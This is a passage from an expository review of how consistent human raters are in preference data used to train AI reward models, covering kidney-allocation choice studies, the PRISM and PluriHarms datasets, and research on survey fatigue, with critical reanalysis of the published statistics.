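| Stable | Stable | 147 | Entropy started low and fell (correlation with session −0.23) | Relying more on the most important fact |
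| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Entropy started higher and fell (−0.19) | Relying more on the most important fact |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Entropy stayed fairly high (−0.08, not significant) | Weighing many facts in much the same way each time |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Entropy was the highest and stayed high, while model shift rose (0.74) | Changing the importance of facts, or answering more randomly |

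Splitting at the median labels about half the raters unstable, however stable the sample is as a whole. The two measures also have a correlation of 0.65, so most people were stable on both or unstable on both. Noisy answers would produce this pattern if they lowered both scores.

The correlation of 0.74 is not strong evidence that the 153 raters who were unstable on both measures kept changing their priorities. Model shift adds up squared changes, so it can never fall from one session to the next, and it would rise steadily even for a rater with fixed priorities and noisy answers. These raters also answered faster than the 55 with unstable answers but stable models, which could mean that they were less careful. The researchers accept that more random answering is a possible explanation.

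Missing sessions may have put some raters in the wrong group. The published formula for a rater's overall model stability adds up the scores for each pair of consecutive sessions but doesn't divide by the number of pairs. If the formula was applied as written, a rater with three sessions and a score of 0.8 for each of the two pairs would get a total of 1.6. A rater with five sessions and a score of 0.5 for each of the four pairs would get 2.0 and appear more stable.

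### Fatigue or a settled view

The 196 raters with stable answers relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. One of the two explanations Keswani and colleagues give is that mental fatigue may have led raters to save effort by looking only at the facts they cared about most. If so, the early answers are better, because raters gave them after considering everything on the screen.

Alternatively, the raters may have been working out what they thought. Few people already have a policy on kidney allocation, so raters may begin by weighing every fact and gradually discover that two or three matter most to them. If so, the simpler rule is a constructed preference that has become settled, and the later answers are better.

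Raters would use fewer facts, give more weight to the most important one and answer more consistently whether they were settling on a view or taking shortcuts because they were tired. The choices cannot distinguish these explanations, because they record which patient a rater picked but not why. A reward model that gave more weight to recent answers could therefore learn either the raters' settled views or their shortcuts.

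Average entropy could also have fallen without any rater's priorities changing, for two reasons. Raters who considered many facts may have left sooner, which would lower the average in later sessions. Checking whether entropy also fell among the 132 people who completed all five sessions would test this. Raters may also have made fewer mistakes with practice, and less noisy answers would produce lower entropy.

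The researchers asked raters who finished the fifth session to score how much each fact had influenced them. The gap between these scores and the fitted importances was largest among raters with stable answers, who said that more facts mattered than their choices suggested. Fatigue may have led them to stop checking facts they still cared about, or they may have preferred to describe themselves as thorough. The evidence is weak because the differences between groups were borderline significant (p = 0.05), and similar comparisons using rankings and written descriptions found no significant differences.

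The timing of answers might help distinguish fatigue from settled views. Fatigue from the task should build up over a 22-minute session and mostly disappear after two days' rest, while a settled view should persist. A researcher could compare the number of facts raters used at the end of one session with the number they used at the start of the next. But raters bored with the whole study would not recover between sessions, so their choices would still look like those of raters with settled views.

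This ambiguity also affects how developers select raters. In this study, the raters who answered most consistently also used the fewest facts. Keeping only consistent raters could therefore favour people who take shortcuts over people who try to weigh everything.

### Predicting the choices

Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict raters' choices. Two were small neural networks, which they trained separately for each rater on 80% of that rater's answers and tested on the remaining 20%. One followed the Bradley-Terry model, and the other predicted the choice directly. The third was GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which they fine-tuned on half of all raters' pooled answers and tested on the other half.

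All three made the most mistakes on raters who were unstable on both measures. The table shows differences in error rate, so 0.16 means 16 more wrong predictions per hundred:

| Comparison | Individual Bradley-Terry network | Pooled GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable on both measures, compared with stable on both | 0.16 higher | 0.05 higher |
| Unstable on both measures, compared with unstable on only one | 0.11 higher | 0.08 higher |
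| Stable on both measures, compared with unstable on only one | About 0.05 lower (implied by the rows above) | 0.03 higher |

Surprisingly, GPT-2 did worse on the most stable raters than on those who were unstable on one measure. The researchers attribute this to pooling the raters' choices. A rater who consistently follows one unusual priority is hard to predict from other people's choices, even though he is easy to predict from his own past choices.

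GPT-2 also made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Any model that predicts the same choice for everyone has a limit on its accuracy when people disagree. If 60% of raters prefer Patient A, such a model will be wrong about at least 40% of them, even if no rater changes their mind. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) estimated this kind of limit by predicting each participant's choices from the majority vote of nine others.

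Pooling does not always reduce accuracy much. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) used kidney choices that researchers at Duke University had collected earlier. With XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, individual models were 91.9% accurate on one dataset and a pooled model 91.5%. On another, the pooled model was more accurate, at 90.9% compared with 89.9%. These models also received details such as raters' locations, which may have helped the pooled model distinguish between raters. The comparison still suggests that some of GPT-2's extra errors came from the model or its training.

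### The error floor set by an unstable rater

Unstable raters would be harder to predict even if their preferences never changed. Let e be the rater's flip rate, and let m be the chance that the model predicts something other than the rater's usual answer. If flips are unpredictable, the model is wrong when exactly one of these happens:

error = m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e

A perfect model has m = 0, so its error rate is e. No model can do better, as long as the flip rate is below one half and nothing reveals which answers will be flips. The formula gives these error rates:

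| Flip rate | Perfect model | Model that misses 10% of usual answers | Model that misses 30% of usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 38% |

Raising the flip rate from 5% to 20% adds 15 percentage points to a perfect model's error rate, but only six points to that of the model that misses 30% of usual answers. The published gaps are similar, at 16 points for the individual networks and five for GPT-2. A difference in flip rates could produce gaps of this size, and explain the smaller gap for the less accurate model, even if nobody's preferences changed over time.

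These flip rates are only illustrations, because most of the test pairs were random and appeared once, so nobody knows how often raters would have changed their answers. Instability can also push errors above the floor, since noisy answers make worse training data, which raises m. Raters who weigh many facts are also harder to learn from with the same number of answers. The association between instability and prediction error is therefore partly arithmetic and partly a real difficulty in learning, and the published comparison does not separate the two.

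Researchers who study recommender systems call a similar limit the magic barrier. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, asked people to rate film trailers several times. Only 35% always gave the same rating, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more. The best possible system would predict each person's average rating for a trailer, and its typical error would equal the spread of that person's ratings. If someone's ratings of a trailer have a standard deviation of half a star, no system can have a typical error below half a star.

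Jasberg and Sizov add that the barrier changes with each new set of answers, so the ranking of two very good systems may change by chance. Chance also affects the scores of the individual kidney networks. A rater with three sessions gave at most 180 answers, which leaves 36 for testing. If that rater's flip rate is 10%, a perfect model's measured error will often be between 5% and 15%. Group averages are more reliable, but one person's score is weak evidence of how good that person's model is.

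Researchers could use the repeated pairs to estimate how much of the gap between stable and unstable raters comes from the floor. They could train models without these pairs, then compare each prediction with the rater's most frequent answer instead of with each answer. If the gap mostly disappeared, the models would have learned the unstable raters' usual preferences well. Raters who are close to 50/50 have no clear usual answer, so the test would need to leave them out or treat them separately.

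Sheraz and colleagues gave a pooled model each rater's stability score as an extra input. With every method, accuracy rose or fell by less than 0.7 percentage points. The error floor helps explain this, since knowing that a rater often wavers does not show which answers will depart from that rater's usual choices.

### How errors grew after training

A constant flip rate raises a model's errors equally on every later day, so it cannot explain errors that grow over time. Keswani and colleagues looked for such growth by training Bradley-Terry networks on one session at a time and testing them on later sessions. For raters who were unstable on both measures, the errors of models trained on session one, three or four increased significantly with the number of questions since training. For models trained on session two, the increase was just short of significance (p = 0.06).

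The growth in error was small. If the logarithm in the published regression is natural, the error rate of models trained on session one rises by about four percentage points between the 10th and 240th later question for raters who were unstable on both measures, and by about two points for those who were stable on both. The two groups were already about ten points apart at the start, so most of the difference in error was present immediately after training.

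Attrition probably does not explain the growth. The number of observations is similar for each later session and roughly matches 132 people answering 60 questions, so the analysis seems to have followed mainly the raters who completed all five sessions. These raters were only 9% of those who took part, which limits how far the result applies.

The models trained on session four were tested only on session five, so all their test questions came from a single sitting. For raters who were unstable on both measures, these models' error rate still rose by about four points between the 10th and 60th question, as much as the session-one models' error rate rose over four sessions. A rise within 22 minutes is too fast to come from a gradual change of moral view over several days, but fatigue can produce it. The estimate is uncertain because few raters reached the fifth session. Analysing errors by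 both a question's position in its session and the number of days since training would show how much of the growth in error each accounts for.

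## Repeated ratings in two datasets of human feedback on AI (PRISM and PluriHarms)

The kidney-allocation studies repeated questions on purpose, but datasets of human feedback on AI rarely include deliberate repeats. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly identical items. They argue that some ratings do not record a preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine different people's answers. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

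### How people rated the items

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. They asked each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two on a subject that reflected the person's values, and two on a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the rater placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100, which the rater could not see. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation and gave two answers to each later message. The whole task took 70 minutes on average.

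Other researchers use these ratings to adapt models to individual people. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, uses them in experiments on personalised fine-tuning, which can work only if a person's ratings are steady enough to learn from.

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to help with each of 150 requests. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help with child trafficking. Everyone rated all 150 requests in a random order, which took a median of 65 minutes. A language model had written 11 versions, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, of each of several thousand seed prompts. Li and colleagues kept at most two versions of any seed and favoured borderline cases.

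Neither dataset was designed to test whether a person rates the same item the same way twice. PRISM raters wrote their own messages, so they repeated an item only by accident, and nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt more than once.

### Searching for near-identical items

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar lists. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They paired prompts with a similarity of at least 0.90 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms, where the prompts were less alike. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

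| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Pairs of ratings | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Raters with at least one such pair | 103 (27%) | 91 (91%) |

Ordinary imprecision can produce differences that exceed this cut-off. If a rater's scores for one item have a standard deviation of ten points, two of those scores will differ by 15 points or more about 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider adds some noise to each person's scores, because it demands more thought than a ranking.

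A changed score also doesn't necessarily change what a reward model learns. If a rater scores every answer 20 points lower in a later conversation, the answers stay in the same order, and a model trained on comparisons uses only that order. One method Ghafouri and colleagues suggest for setting the cut-off is to find how large a difference would reverse a comparison, but the 15-point rule does not use this method.

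The bigger problem is that many of the 136 PRISM pairs were not repeats. The rater sent the same message twice in 135 pairs, but also received the same answer twice in only 65. Most of the other pairs contain two different answers to the same message, which a rater may reasonably score differently. In 44 of the 65 pairs, both answers also came from the same model.

Nobody has published how many identical items received similar scores, so these 44 cases do not give a rate. They would be about 7% of the repeats if all 547 consistent pairs were also exact repeats, and a much larger share if few of those pairs were.

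The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 392 of the 673 pairs of ratings were for prompts that really differed in harm. In about 106 of those 392, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. These sensible answers make up more than two-fifths of the 240 pairs counted as inconsistent.

### How 20% became 56%

An appendix gives a much higher figure for PRISM, with the median rater inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure cannot come from the 683 pairs, because only 27% of the raters in that set had any inconsistent pair, so the median rater's rate there was zero.

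The 56% appears to come from a wider search with the same similarity threshold. That search produced 43,933 pairs from nearly 1,400 raters, and 54.9% of the pairs were rated at least 15 points apart. Judging by its size, this pool may consist mainly of pairs in which different models answered the same opening message. Four answers to a message form six pairs, so 8,011 conversations could supply up to 48,066 such pairs. If they do make up most of the pool, most of its "inconsistencies" are people preferring one model's answer to another's.

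This would also explain why the rate of inconsistency in the wider pool stayed between 54.0% and 54.9% as the minimum similarity rose from 0.60 to 1.00. If the pairs had been loose matches between different prompts, raising the minimum should have brought the scores closer together. The 56% therefore does not estimate how often people contradict themselves.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

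Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four kinds, drawing on several decades of work in political science and psychology.

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in a 1964 study that many people's answers to policy questions hardly predicted their answers to the same questions at another time. These people seemed to have no stable opinion for the survey to measure, and may have answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers. Even well-informed people may have no stable opinion on something they have never considered, and a rater may never have considered which of two polite refusals is better.

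In his 1995 article *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people do not have a complete ranking of their options in their heads, so their preferences can change with how they are asked. This is why people may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, and why "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices.

In the political scientist John Zaller's account of how this could work, a person holds many considerations about an issue, some on each side, and each response depends on which ones come to mind. A person who thinks an AI's answer about a celebrity is fair but also evasive might score it high one time and low another.

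If Zaller is right, averaging many answers from one person will give the balance of that person's considerations, which is useful for a reward model to learn, whereas averaging non-attitudes gives nothing meaningful. But averaging constructed preferences helps only if the questions bring different considerations to mind.

The other two kinds are genuine preferences and measurement artefacts, which arise when a rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving non-attitudes out of training, asking more carefully in cases where people construct their preferences, and fixing tasks that cause artefacts. Genuine preferences can then serve as training data.

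Retests do not reveal artefacts caused by raters interpreting the same question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may give the same answers on every retest, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

### The 44 repeated items in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 exact repeats as follows:

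| Kind of answer | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 points | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 points | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 points | An answer that merely repeated the rater's question scored 47 and 1 |
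| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 points | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores were at least 15 points apart, so it is not the share of all human feedback that consists of non-attitudes. The search for exact repeats also favoured short, formulaic messages, which people are most likely to send twice and models are most likely to answer in the same words. Greetings, thanks and similar exchanges made up 18 of the 44 cases, while only four concerned contested values. The greeting with three scores may account for three of the cases, since three scores form three pairs.

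The researchers classified the cases themselves, coding each one for the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether several criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They combined these codes by judgement, without a fixed formula, and reported no measure of agreement between coders. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

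Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the subjective, value-laden or task-based ones. They take this as evidence that their categories capture a real distinction. But content type was one of their criteria for assigning the categories, so a strong association between the two was likely from the start.

The ratings may also have been much closer together than a retest requires. After the opening message, a rater saw two answers from the same model at each turn, and an exact repeat would arise most easily if the model wrote the same answer twice in one turn. The remark about insurrection replies to something earlier in a conversation, so few people would type it in two separate conversations. If such repeats came from a single turn, the rater scored both answers within moments and had little time to change views.

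Other explanations then become more likely. A rater faced with two identical answers might score one higher just to choose a winner, or might move only one slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples that the researchers print include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. For opening messages, the rater scored up to four answers together, so the score may also depend on the other answers shown. The same greeting could score higher beside worse answers.

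### The same request in different words

PluriHarms allowed a test of framing, which is the effect of wording on judgements about the same thing. Seven pairs of prompts passed the similarity threshold. One researcher decided that three of them made the same request in different words:

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm ratings | Raters no more than 15 points apart | Raters more than 30 points apart |
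|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89.0% | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63.3% | 22.2% |
| Running a nuclear reactor unsafely | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58.2% | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of ratings changed by more than 30 points. One rater gave one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that these raters constructed their preferences from the surface wording.

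The evidence differs from pair to pair. On the reactor prompts, the average differed by 15 points between the two versions. Either a framing effect or a real difference in meaning could explain this. The version with the higher average asked for a rapid increase and mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other asked for maximum power and mentioned suppressing automatic shutdowns. Raters could reasonably consider the first more reckless.

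On the app prompts, the averages were almost equal, although more than one rater in five rated the two versions over 30 points apart. Some raters must have found the first version much worse and others the second. This fits individual wavering or different readings of the details better than a shared framing effect, which would push most people the same way. One version specified that the researcher would not exploit the weaknesses, and the other asked for detailed steps.

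The near-duplicate pairs in PluriHarms may not have been equivalent. The dataset could include two versions of the same seed prompt, which the language model had written to differ in harm. If a pair came from one seed, Li and colleagues intended raters to score its two prompts differently.

For the other four pairs, the same researcher decided which prompt was more harmful, using rules such as "more graphic" or "aimed at younger children". Raters put the supposedly less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. One gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a longer, more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues read these reversals as non-attitudes, although they accept that some could reflect unusual values. In 65.1% of cases the two scores were within 15 points of each other, so most raters saw little difference where the researcher expected one.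 (The main text defines these classes differently from the appendix, but only the appendix's definitions fit the total of 240 inconsistent pairs.)

The researchers also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded prompts. Average ratings shifted by 17.7 points between versions, and the shift was statistically significant for one of the two pairs. Two participants (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the average could move that far only if those two changed their scores by a very large amount or nearly everyone else's scores moved in the same direction.

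Other results from PluriHarms suggest that its ratings contain much stable information. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when they gave it everyone's average ratings instead. If most ratings were non-attitudes, a person's own answers would not help this much. Some of the gain may come from habits in using the scale, such as rating everything high, which can be stable without reflecting a considered view.

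### Are less consistent raters more lenient?

Random mistakes partly cancel out when developers combine many raters, but Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistency in PluriHarms pushes the results in one direction. They split raters at the median inconsistency ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with a rater's average harm rating. If this holds, treating all raters equally makes the labels more permissive than the consistent raters would choose.

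However, the inconsistency ratio does not use repeated or reworded prompts. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores

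A ratio of 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. A low ratio means that the rater gives similar scores to all the prompts in a theme. But some prompts in a theme can be much more harmful than others. A rater who scores a question about preventing self-harm at 10 and a request for self-harm methods at 90 will have a higher ratio than one who scores both at 90. A higher ratio may therefore reflect careful distinctions rather than inconsistency.

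The limits of the scale could also produce part of the result, because someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the rater's own variance deals with the simplest version of this problem, since the numerator and denominator both shrink. Some of the problem remains because the random sets come from all 150 prompts, while the themes leave some out. The language models could assign a prompt to no theme, and this seems most likely for mild prompts.

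An invented example shows the effect. Suppose there are 20 prompts. Fifteen belong to three serious themes, and the five prompts in each theme deserve scores of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The other five are mild, deserve 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and belong to no theme. One rater gives exactly these scores. A strict rater adds 40 to each but cannot go above 100, and a lenient rater subtracts 40 but cannot go below 0. None of them ever wavers:

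| Rater | Average rating | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 | 0 |
| Middle | 70 | 0.48 |
| Lenient | 31.5 | 0.62 |

The strict rater seems perfectly consistent because every prompt in the serious themes gets 100, while ratings in the random sets vary because those sets include mild prompts. If the five mild prompts formed a fourth theme, the average ratios would be 0.48, 0.48 and 0.52, and the pattern would almost disappear. The scale's limits can therefore create a negative correlation without any real inconsistency, but only with certain mixes of themes. It is unknown how much of the −0.65 correlation is due to the scale's limits.

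To settle this, the researchers could recalculate the ratio using only prompts that belong to a theme, and leave out raters with many scores at 0 or 100. They could also test whether raters whose scores moved by more than 30 points on the reworded prompts were more lenient than others. If so, that would link leniency to a more direct sign of inconsistency.

### How many harm labels changed

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small groups of raters to see how the difference would affect training data. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent half of the raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

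The appendix gives different numbers. Using only the more consistent half of raters, instead of all of them, changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. These counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, so the headline figure may be their sum. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed 11% of the labels.

Removing any half of the raters would change some labels, particularly since PluriHarms favours borderline prompts. Comparing the result with those from removing many random halves would show how many changes came from using the inconsistency ratio to choose which raters to remove.

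The changes also don't show that the consistent raters were right. If the ratio partly measures how finely someone distinguishes between prompts in a theme, removing raters with high scores would discard the people who notice the difference between a safety question and a dangerous request. A model trained on the remaining labels might refuse more safety questions as well as more dangerous requests.

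### Objections and the cost of checking

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that reward models already allow for noise, and that training methods could be extended to handle these errors too. They are sympathetic to this, but point out that the errors depend on the wording and the type of content, so adding more raters would not remove them.

Another objection is that raters were not paying attention. The researchers reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that those who remained could clearly tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. As with the easy kidney pairs, steady answers to the easy Goldman Sachs prompts are evidence against random lapses in attention. Only 5% of raters changed their ratings by more than 30 points on these prompts, compared with 22% and 24% on the other two pairs. But raters who skimmed would still rate easy prompts consistently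 and could miss details in the harder ones.

Their reply is weaker for PRISM. They argue that inattention would not produce non-attitudes on generic messages and constructed preferences on value-laden ones. But those labels depended partly on the type of content, so careless raters could have produced the same 44 pairs of scores and received the same labels.

Critics can also point out that models trained on human feedback work well in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this and offer three possible explanations, without choosing between them: the bad ratings may be harmless in typical use, models may learn useful patterns despite them, or the human evaluations of the finished models may have the same faults.

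A basic check of raters adds little to a project's cost. For a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings and $250 to a budget of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true test-retest agreement is 80% will usually match on 13 to 19 of them (65% to 95%), so 15 repeats can identify only very erratic raters. The example project has five raters, who would each see 100 repeats, so it could measure their agreement more precisely.

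Repeated ratings alone cannot distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference. To tell them apart, the researchers suggest adding reworded versions of some items, which they expect to raise the total cost of checking to 15–25% of the annotation budget. A full study, with retests after one or two weeks and interviews with raters, would add 50% or more.

This spending may not produce a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or down-weighting ratings by their measures improves one. A fair test would need to separate consistency from strictness, since removing raters with a high inconsistency ratio also removes many lenient ones. Researchers could compare the effect of removing those raters with the effect of removing equally lenient raters whose ratios are low.

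## Thirty choice tasks in one sitting: experiments on survey fatigue

Raters in PRISM and PluriHarms typically worked for more than an hour, which is long enough to tire, but neither dataset was designed to show whether they did. Survey researchers have tested for fatigue directly with conjoint experiments, in which a rater repeatedly chooses between two options shown side by side, each described by a list of facts. Economists use closely related surveys, called discrete choice experiments, to estimate, for example, how much travellers would pay for a faster journey.

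The task closely resembles preference labelling. The main difference is that researchers set the facts at random, so they can measure how much each one affects the choice. With two chatbot answers, nobody knows in advance which features matter to the rater.

### Thirty pairs of presidential candidates

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2018), in *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, tested how many choices people can make before they start satisficing. They recruited 4,921 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1,613 through Survey Sampling International, whose members take fewer surveys. Each rater saw 30 pairs of hypothetical candidates for US president, far more than in most conjoint studies, and chose one candidate from each pair. Every pair showed the candidates' education and party. Each rater also saw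 between two and 18 other facts about the candidates, from policy positions to favourite sport.

They judged the quality of the answers by how strongly education and party affected them. If every rater stopped reading and clicked at random, both effects would fall to zero. If 10% of raters did so, the effects would fall by about 10%. These are the results from Mechanical Turk:

| | First task | Second task | 30th task |
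|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of education on the chance of choosing a candidate | 18.6 points | 15.2 points | 14.0 points |
| Effect of party on the chance of choosing a candidate | 26.3 points | 23.8 points | 23.3 points |
| Variation in choices that the two facts explain | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

Most of the decline came between the first and second tasks, which is too early for fatigue. From the second task to the 30th, the effect of education fell by 8% and the effect of party by 2%, both small enough to be chance. Very few raters on Mechanical Turk dropped out, so attrition does not explain the steady results. The other sample showed the same pattern.

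Raters can also save effort by looking only at the fact they care about most, as some of the kidney-allocation raters may have done. That would have kept the effect of party high while the others fell. But the effects of age, military service and policy positions also held up, so this was probably not widespread. Practice may also have hidden some fatigue, which is harder to rule out. Each rater saw the same facts in the same order throughout, which would make later tables quicker to read.

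Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024), a conference abstract, describes three studies with 32 tasks each. The studies used trap questions and measured how well a model fitted the choices. They found some fatigue but few practical consequences. The company sells software for such surveys.

### More facts in each comparison

A pair of long chatbot answers takes more reading than a short table. *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of more reading by adding filler facts to each table.

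The fillers had to be unrelated to the facts under study. If a table gives only a candidate's party, raters may use it to guess the candidate's position on same-sex marriage. Adding that position would then weaken the effect of party even if everyone read carefully. To find suitable fillers, the researchers showed people a candidate's party, age and positions on two issues, and asked them to guess other facts. They kept a fact as a filler if none of the four details shifted the guesses by more than seven percentage points. Five of the 16 facts met this standard. The researchers later added untested fillers that seemed equally unrelated.

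Other raters then chose between 15 pairs of candidates for the US Senate, with up to 35 fillers in each table. On Mechanical Turk, sharing a rater's party raised a candidate's chances by 19.8 percentage points without fillers and by at least 14.7 points however many were added. Among Survey Sampling International's members, the effect of sharing a rater's position on same-sex marriage fell from 19.0 points without fillers to 12.2 points with 35. Raters therefore responded less to the important facts in very long tables, but still used them.

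The declines were larger in a second study, about hotel rooms. An ocean view raised a room's chances by 17.5 points with no fillers, 14.1 points with six and 8.2 points with 18. The effect of having to pay for internet access also fell by more than half.

These larger declines may have occurred because raters cared about the fillers, not because they were careless. The hotel fillers included details that guests might care about, such as pillow material, while most of the candidate fillers were trivial. Suppose a careful rater always prefers an ocean view but cares more about the pillows, which come in two equally common materials. The pillows will differ in half of all pairs and decide those choices, so the effect of the view will halve even though the rater has read everything. The candidate study is therefore better evidence of how a heavy reading load affects attention.

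### Separating errors from changed preferences

When a fact has less effect late in a survey, raters may be making more errors or may care less about that fact. Choice researchers separate these explanations by adding a scale parameter, α, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = σ(α × (score(A) − score(B)))

A smaller α brings every choice closer to 50/50. If one option scores 2 points higher, a rater chooses it 88% of the time when α is 1, but 73% of the time when α is 0.5.

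Suppose a traveller's choices imply a weight of −0.10 for each minute of travel and −0.50 for each dollar of cost. The traveller would pay $0.20 to save a minute, or $12 to save an hour. If tiredness causes more errors and halves α, the fitted weights will shrink to −0.05 and −0.25, but their ratio will stay the same and an hour will still be worth $12. If the traveller instead starts to care half as much about time, only the time weight will shrink, so the ratio will change and an hour will be worth $6.

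However, a change in the ratios could still come from fatigue. A tired traveller who looks only at the price will appear to care less about time. The kidney choices are ambiguous in the same way.

### Early learning and later fatigue

Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, applied this method to five transport surveys from four countries, covering nine groups of travellers who each made 8 to 16 choices. They revisited an influential 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, which found that errors increased over up to 16 successive choices. All five surveys randomised the order of the questions, so a rise in errors could not come from putting the harder questions last.

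None of the nine groups showed a steady fall in α. In one group of drivers in Atlanta, α was 23% higher at the eighth question than at the first, which suggests that they were learning the task. Allowing for changes in α made little difference to the main results. For Danish commuters, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was 55.5 kroner without this adjustment and 53.4 kroner with it.

Among Danish travellers who were not commuting, α fell by 65% after the first question and only partly recovered, but this drop does not seem to reflect fatigue. α was high in the first question because these travellers chose the left-hand option so often that their choices were easy to predict. Travel time had no significant effect on those choices, which revealed little about what the travellers valued.

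Hess and colleagues suggest that the 1994 study found more fatigue because participants kept comparing pairs of the same nine options until all nine could be ranked. Seeing the same options repeatedly may have bored them. Preference labelling can create the same problem when raters compare several answers to one prompt in turn.

Hess and colleagues report mixed results in their review of earlier research. In health research, Phillips, Johnson and Maddala found more errors in the second half of a 12-question survey. Bech, Kjaer and Lauridsen gave people 5, 9, 13 or 17 questions. Compared with the 5-question survey, errors were slightly higher with 17 questions but lower with 9. In Brazell and Louviere's experiment with 96 questions, answers became more consistent up to a point and then less so, which means a short survey might end before the decline begins.

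Fatigue may also depend on how people take a survey. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, surveyed people about high-speed internet services by post and online. Answer quality stayed constant among people who replied by post but declined among those who answered online. This may be because people can easily take breaks from a paper form, though the two samples may also have differed in other ways. The online group is closer to the people who label AI outputs.

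Averages can also hide differences between people. In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) studied choices about protecting rare fish in an Irish lake. They divided the questions into early, middle and late phases and estimated what share of people changed their preferences or error rates between phases. About two-thirds of people were stable throughout. Among the rest, the most common pattern was learning in the early phase followed by fatigue in the late phase.

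If a third of raters became 25% less responsive to a fact, its average effect would fall by only about 8%, the same as the decline for education between the second and 30th presidential choices. So the average can stay nearly flat even when a minority of raters tire markedly. But Campbell and colleagues inferred their groups from a statistical model and interpreted changes partly by when they occurred, so they could have counted someone who changed their mind near the end as tired.

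### Asking the first question again

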